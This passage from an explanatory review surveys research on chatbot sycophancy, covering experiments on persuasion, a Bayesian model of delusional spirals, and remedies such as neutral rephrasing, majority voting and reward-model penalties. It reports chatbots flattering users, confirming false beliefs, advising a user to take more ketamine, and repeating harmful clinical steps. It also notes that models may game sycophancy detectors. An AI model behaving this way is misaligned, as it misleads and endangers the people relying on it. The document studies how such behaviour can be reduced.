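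The chatbot was nevertheless sycophantic, flattering people and giving 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But it still gave about 10 opposing arguments for every 16 supporting ones, and people had probably thought of fewer of the opposing ones themselves. Talking to the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information generally outweighed the sycophancy.

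The more sycophantic version brought people together less, and its results didn't differ significantly from those with no conversation. So the extra sycophancy seems to have reduced the benefit people got from advice without leaving them worse off than if they had decided alone. The ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to have been unusually balanced, since it was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models that the researchers tested with the same opening messages.

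The experiment is limited evidence about the driver for two reasons. Participants had only just read about each task, so they were leaning one way rather than defending a belief they had held for years. An average improvement can also hide false confirmations. If a chatbot corrects 20 people but leaves 10 others surer of a mistake, the average will still look good.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no conversation, so they could measure harm compared with no AI. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with unbiased examples, and Cheng and her co-authors compared agreement with disapproval. These results don't conflict, because a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than an impartial one and still better than nothing. Someone who would otherwise have asked a mechanic loses more by asking a sycophantic chatbot than someone who would have asked nobody.

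### How a false belief could spiral

The experiments involve small changes, but some users have come to believe extraordinary things. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations left people with such delusions. Some of these people acted on their beliefs, though case reports can't show that sycophancy was the cause.

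Chandra and colleagues built a model to find out whether sycophantic agreement could be harmful. In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion, and is more likely to state the one she finds more probable. The chatbot then has two pieces of news and mentions one. If vaccines are safe, each piece of news has a 60 per cent chance of making them look safe and a 40 per cent chance of making them look dangerous. If they are dangerous, the chances are reversed. An impartial chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, true or not. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the conversation continues for 100 rounds.

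Each report changes the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by a factor of 1.5. To become 99 per cent sure that they are dangerous when they are safe, she has to hear at least 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is less than 1 per cent. If every answer is sycophantic, it is about 50 per cent, because the chatbot tends to reinforce whichever opinion she happens to state first. Even when only one answer in 10 is sycophantic, the risk is significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

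Making the chatbot stick to the truth helped but didn't solve the problem. Even when vaccines are safe, each piece of news has a 40 per cent chance of looking alarming, so a user who says she is worried will hear alarming news 40 per cent of the time from an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot instead picks whichever of two true stories suits her, she will hear it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). Because this is more than half the time, her worry tends to grow. With five stories to choose from, the chatbot could find an alarming one 92 per cent of the time.

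These results depend on the user assuming that the chatbot is impartial. She makes the same mistake as the driver who overestimates how much evidence three agreements provide. She also has no other source of information, and a single conversation with a doctor she trusted could outweigh many rounds of weak evidence. Chandra and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't blame delusional spirals on insufficient epistemic vigilance. That seems too strong for this user, because she never suspects the chatbot, even though she weighs each of its reports correctly.

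A better-informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. In the simulations, she ended up wrong much less often than a less informed user. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of answers were sycophantic, she was still wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, she noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the answers. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

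There is a limit to how often this can happen. If someone's confidence is well founded, only about 1 in 100 of the things she is 99 per cent sure of will be false. So a user who starts undecided, reasons perfectly and is right about the mix of chatbots she might meet can become that sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 100. A particular chatbot may mislead her more often, but others must then mislead her less often. Chandra and colleagues stress that even small risks matter with so many users. But the model gives much more reason to worry about people who trust chatbots too much than about ideal reasoners who know the mix of chatbots they might meet.

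People in the model don't check agreeable claims any less carefully than other claims, so sycophancy could cause harm even if the first step of the argument about content vigilance were false. If people do check agreeable claims less carefully, as the psychological experiments suggest, the risk may be greater than in the model.

### Users who want the truth and users who want agreement

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, extend this model with the economic idea of cheap talk, which means messages that carry no expense or penalty for the sender. Suppose two people tell a chatbot, "I think my neighbor is watching me." One wants to find out whether it is true, and the other has already decided and wants confirmation. A chatbot that supports the stated belief gives both the same answer, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. This result follows almost directly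 from the assumptions that the chatbot can't see what the user wants and gains nothing by finding out.

Beaumaster and Schrater argue that pushback would distinguish users who seek the truth from users who want agreement. They assume that a conversation is worth *v* to each user, and that a challenge of size *F* from the chatbot reduces that value by 0.2*F* for the truth-seeker and 0.8*F* for the other user. If *F* is between 1.25*v* and 5*v*, the conversation is still worthwhile for the truth-seeker but not for the user who wants agreement, so the two should react differently.

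In simulations, a chatbot that was sycophantic 90 per cent of the time and never pushed back led 54 per cent of users to become more than 90 per cent sure that the neighbour was a spy. With pushback, this happened to 0.8 per cent of the truth-seekers and 38.7 per cent of the others. But the size of that gap depends on how strongly the researchers assumed the second group would resist. When they halved the resistance, the figures were 6.1 and 11.2 per cent. The simulations assume that there are two such kinds of user, and don't show that real people divide this way.

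Beaumaster and Schrater also replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o but kept the simulated users. When instructed to be highly sycophantic, GPT-4o sent every user into a spiral if the researchers counted its many ambiguous replies as confirming the belief, and 56 per cent of users if they counted those replies the other way. Without such instructions, it caused almost no spirals. This fits the finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and suggests that the danger depends heavily on how a company sets up its chatbot.

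### Short conversations and long ones

Most of the evidence from real people comes from conversations that lasted minutes. The typical participant finished Batista and Griffiths' study in 5.4 minutes, and the live discussions of personal conflicts stopped after eight exchanges, whereas Torres talked to his chatbot for weeks. Experiments this short can't show whether an effect too small to detect would build up over time, or whether an immediate effect would last.

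Longer use could make things worse, as it could for the driver, whose confidence grows with each agreement. But it also gives people more chances to find out that the chatbot was wrong. If the driver's car won't start a week after she changes the battery, she will have good reason to doubt both her diagnosis and the chatbot. Someone who doesn't apologise to his sister gets much less feedback, because he never sees how she would have responded.

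Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some indirect evidence about regular users. The ordinary chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved others. Weekly users may have learned to get more out of a chatbot's advice, or may have been more open to advice to begin with.

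## What makes people or models catch the errors that agreement hides?

A driver who wrongly blames her battery might discover her mistake if she checked the chatbot's answer more carefully, asked without revealing her opinion, or used a model that hadn't learned to agree during training. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but most measured only the models' answers.

| Remedy | Step of the argument it targets | Do people catch more errors? |
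|---|---|---|
| Warning users about AI errors | Light checking | Sometimes, though not shown for errors that match their beliefs |
| Intellectual humility | Light checking | Perhaps, but the evidence is a correlation |
| Examples that don't follow the user's guess | Agreement in the conversation | Yes, in a number puzzle |
| Neutral questions, or a vote over many answers | Agreement in the conversation | Not tested; models agree less |
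| Different raters | Approval of agreeing answers | Not tested |
| New training examples or a corrected reward model | Training that reinforces agreement | Not tested; models agree less |

### Warning people about the AI

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures and was wrong about 10, all with the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures alone.

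In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 per cent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors while the AI advised | Errors afterwards |
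|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, although the only significant difference in the first was between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group told nothing, in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had its help, but the warned group no longer did. The warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, however, so this is only weak evidence that the warning had a lasting benefit.

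Participants knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those who received its advice said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the actual 17 per cent. They still followed its advice on many of the pictures it got wrong.

In the first experiment, people who read about the 20 per cent error rate did about as well as the others when the AI was right, so the warning didn't simply make them contradict it more. The task was easy enough that anyone who looked properly could usually see the answer. Vicente and Matute invented the disease so that nobody would have prior beliefs about it, and the AI's errors conflicted with what people could see. The driver can't see the answer so easily, and the AI's error confirms what she already believes. If a warning makes her think again, she may just reach the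 same wrong answer. It would help her more if it persuaded her to pay for a battery test.

### Doubting your own belief

Intellectual humility means recognising that you could be wrong and being willing to change your mind. In principle it suits this problem better than distrust of AI, because users miss the error by checking it against their own mistaken belief.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish students how humble they were about their health knowledge. Each student then read one of three conversations that GPT-4 had written about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one included the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one included the claim that electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign nerve pathways.

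| Conversation | Average credibility (out of 7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 |

Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible but were no more sceptical of the accurate conversation. They seem to have been better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to believe things. But only 33 students read each conversation, and the correlations for the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific versions didn't differ significantly when compared directly. A regression that combined the two pseudoscientific groups did show a significant difference, which the researchers call suggestive. They didn't measure education or health literacy, either of which might explain the pattern.

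The researchers also didn't ask what the students already believed about exercise, so the study can't show whether humility helps people catch errors that match their beliefs. It may not, since over 70 per cent of the students gave themselves the top score for openness to new information, yet about 60 per cent preferred health sources that confirmed what they already believed. The study doesn't show that teaching people humility would help them catch errors, either.

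The students found the conversation equally credible whether or not they recognised that an AI was involved. Labelling text as chatbot-written may therefore do little to make people check it.

### Asking for the other side

A more practical habit is to ask the chatbot for the best case against your view. The closest evidence comes from the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. People whose chatbot gave examples that contradicted their guess found the rule more often than those who used the ordinary chatbot. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and people hadn't asked for those examples.

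Random examples did better still, probably in part because a counterexample to one wrong theory can fit another. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "numbers going up by 2" but not "numbers going up by equal steps", whereas 14-4-8 rules out both. Similarly, a driver who asks a chatbot only for objections to her battery theory may switch to blaming the starter motor. If she asks what could cause all her symptoms, the chatbot is more likely to mention the alternator.

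A chatbot can argue against almost any view on request, so the existence of its argument isn't evidence that the view is wrong. The user has to judge the reasons it gives. Participants in Trouche and colleagues' study judged their own arguments fairly well when they thought the arguments were someone else's, though they also rejected many good ones.

People may not think to ask a neutral question. The paper on the number puzzle cites research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searching online used terms such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and didn't recognise that their searches were one-sided.

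### Asking without telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into 10 statements, some plain and some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the answers for sycophancy.

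Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for the other prompts were 24 percentage points higher, and they rose as the user expressed more certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. Scores were also higher after "I believe" than after "the user believes".

The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question.

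Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the study can't show that the models made fewer false statements. It had no human participants, so it can't show that users caught more errors either.

Hiding an opinion should still help, because a chatbot can't echo a view it hasn't been given. Suppose, as before, that the driver is 60 per cent sure the battery is at fault, and that a chatbot told users' views agrees with 95 per cent of those who are right and 90 per cent of those who are wrong. If she hides her view, it names the battery as the cause 80 per cent of the time when the battery is at fault and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't.

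| | She states her view | She hides her view |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence if the chatbot blames the battery | 61% | 86% |
| Justified confidence if it blames something else | 43% | 27% |
| Chance that it contradicts her if she is wrong | 10% | 80% |

When she hides her view, the chatbot's agreement is better evidence, and she is much more likely to find out if she is mistaken. She should still mention the flickering warning light, because it is evidence about the car. The chatbot may still make the same mistake she does, as the AI in the melanoma experiment often made the same mistakes as the clinicians.

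Some Reddit users already reword their questions for this reason. But *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that the people most at risk, such as those who are isolated or looking for therapy, may be the least likely to develop this habit. A company could help them by building the rewording step into its chatbot.

### Using a doctor's opinion without copying it

Sometimes the user's opinion is too useful to hide from the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with and without notes from a simulated clinician. When the notes included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did without notes. When the notes left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often than without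 notes, and GPT-4o listed it 29.8 points less often.

The misleading notes also recommended tests and treatments that could harm the patient, and models often repeated these recommendations. GPT-5 repeated fewer when it reasoned for longer, but the researchers found no consistent benefit across model families. They got better results by running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs.

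| Potential harm | Harmful steps repeated in at least one run | Harmful steps left after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These figures overstate the benefit to someone who would otherwise see a single answer, because one run usually contains fewer harmful steps than 20 runs combined. The vote also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations.

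Taking a majority vote across repeated runs can make errors more likely if the model usually agrees with the user. Suppose a model repeats a user's mistake in 30 per cent of runs, each independent of the others. The mistake will appear in a majority of 20 runs only about 2 per cent of the time. If the model repeats it in 70 per cent of runs, that figure rises to about 95 per cent.

The researchers also told three of the models that the clinician was inexperienced, added a note that the clinician was unsure, or did both. On average, these changes cut the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs from 24.2 to 1.2 per cent, and the models still benefited from good notes. This fits Dubois and colleagues' finding that models agree more with users who sound certain. GPT-5 still repeated many of the severely harmful steps in at least one run. The clinicians were simulated, so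 nobody knows whether real doctors would have noticed the remaining errors.

### Changing what training rewards

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because they want to support the user or because they hold the same false belief. Removing the user's opinion from the prompt that raters see could help with the first problem, but solving the second requires raters who don't share that belief.

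Suppose that people who hold a misconception always choose the answer that repeats it, and everyone else chooses the correction. If the users who hold it rate the answers, the false answer always wins. If 30 per cent of the population holds it and the developer picks raters at random, the false answer wins 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.85 points below the correction. But if 70 per cent of people hold it, the reward model scores the false answer 0.85 points above the correction. Independent raters would therefore help more with uncommon mistakes than with common ones, for which the developer needs experts or some way to check the facts.

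Another approach is to change the training examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that training models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth made them less likely to follow users' wrong opinions. The training worked best after the researchers removed claims the model couldn't correctly identify as true or false, because such examples can't teach a model to follow the truth instead of the user.

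In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a neutrally worded question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the user suggested a wrong one. A second method trained the model to have similar internal activations in both cases. The table shows how often models avoided a user's wrong suggestion, with their accuracy on neutral questions in brackets.

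| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

The gains were large for the two Gemma models and small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out less sycophantic. Training on answers from an older model instead made Gemini more sycophantic and cut its accuracy on neutral questions to 66.4 per cent. Consistency training also preserves the model's own errors, so a model that blames the battery when asked neutrally learns to keep doing so. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can worsen other bad behaviour a model already has.

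A developer can also correct the reward model directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*A*(*x*, *y*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer had a lead of 2.75, a penalty of the same size would cancel the lead and keep agreement with users' mistakes at 20 per cent instead of letting it rise to 80. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested their version, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024.

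The penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. The model may also learn to exploit gaps in the detector. For example, it could learn never to tell the driver she is right, but to mention only facts that point to the battery.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that scores answers on named qualities, so developers can see how much each quality counts. In one case, sycophancy raised the score, even though the preferences behind the score came from a model following written principles that discourage sycophancy. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, three models' judgements of a text still depended on whether the user said they liked it, but less than before. The same was true for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

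Correcting the reward model may still leave sycophancy that began earlier in training. Yang and colleagues searched their models' training data for text that activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most came from instruction tuning. This is a reason to check the example answers as well as the ratings, though it doesn't prove that those datasets caused sycophancy.

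None of these training studies measured whether users caught more errors. A less sycophantic model can still help by wrongly agreeing with users less often, which leaves them fewer errors to catch. This seems to have happened with the less sycophantic chatbot that Bo and colleagues' programming students used.

### Resisting users who are right

A model that resists users when they are wrong can also resist them when they are right. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one when it was right. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 86.4 per cent of the corrections and kept 54.3 per cent of its right answers. With the most reasoning, it accepted only 26.3 per cent of the corrections but kept 93.8 per cent of its right answers.

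Which version is better depends on how often the clinician is right when the two disagree. If these rates apply and one of the two is right in each disagreement, extra reasoning increases the number of correct final diagnoses only if the clinician is right in less than about 40 per cent of disagreements. A specialist may be right more often than that, and would then do better with the more pliable version.

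Tests that use only mistaken users can miss a model's tendency to needlessly contradict users who are right. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test, the user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have done well. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) raises the same concern about interventions inside a model, but its test set was too small to measure the effect. A fair test would also include users who are right and count how often the model needlessly contradicts them.

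Less agreement can also lower users' approval, as it did for Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot and in Cheng's experiments, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy.

Some users want support more than a second opinion. According to an article about *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois and colleagues, validation or emotional support may be entirely appropriate in some conversations. If a woman whose father has just died writes that she did all she could for him, a chatbot that turns her statement into a question and lists arguments on both sides will probably hurt her. It could comfort her without claiming to know whether she was right, but a rule that every statement must be rewritten as a question makes that difficult.
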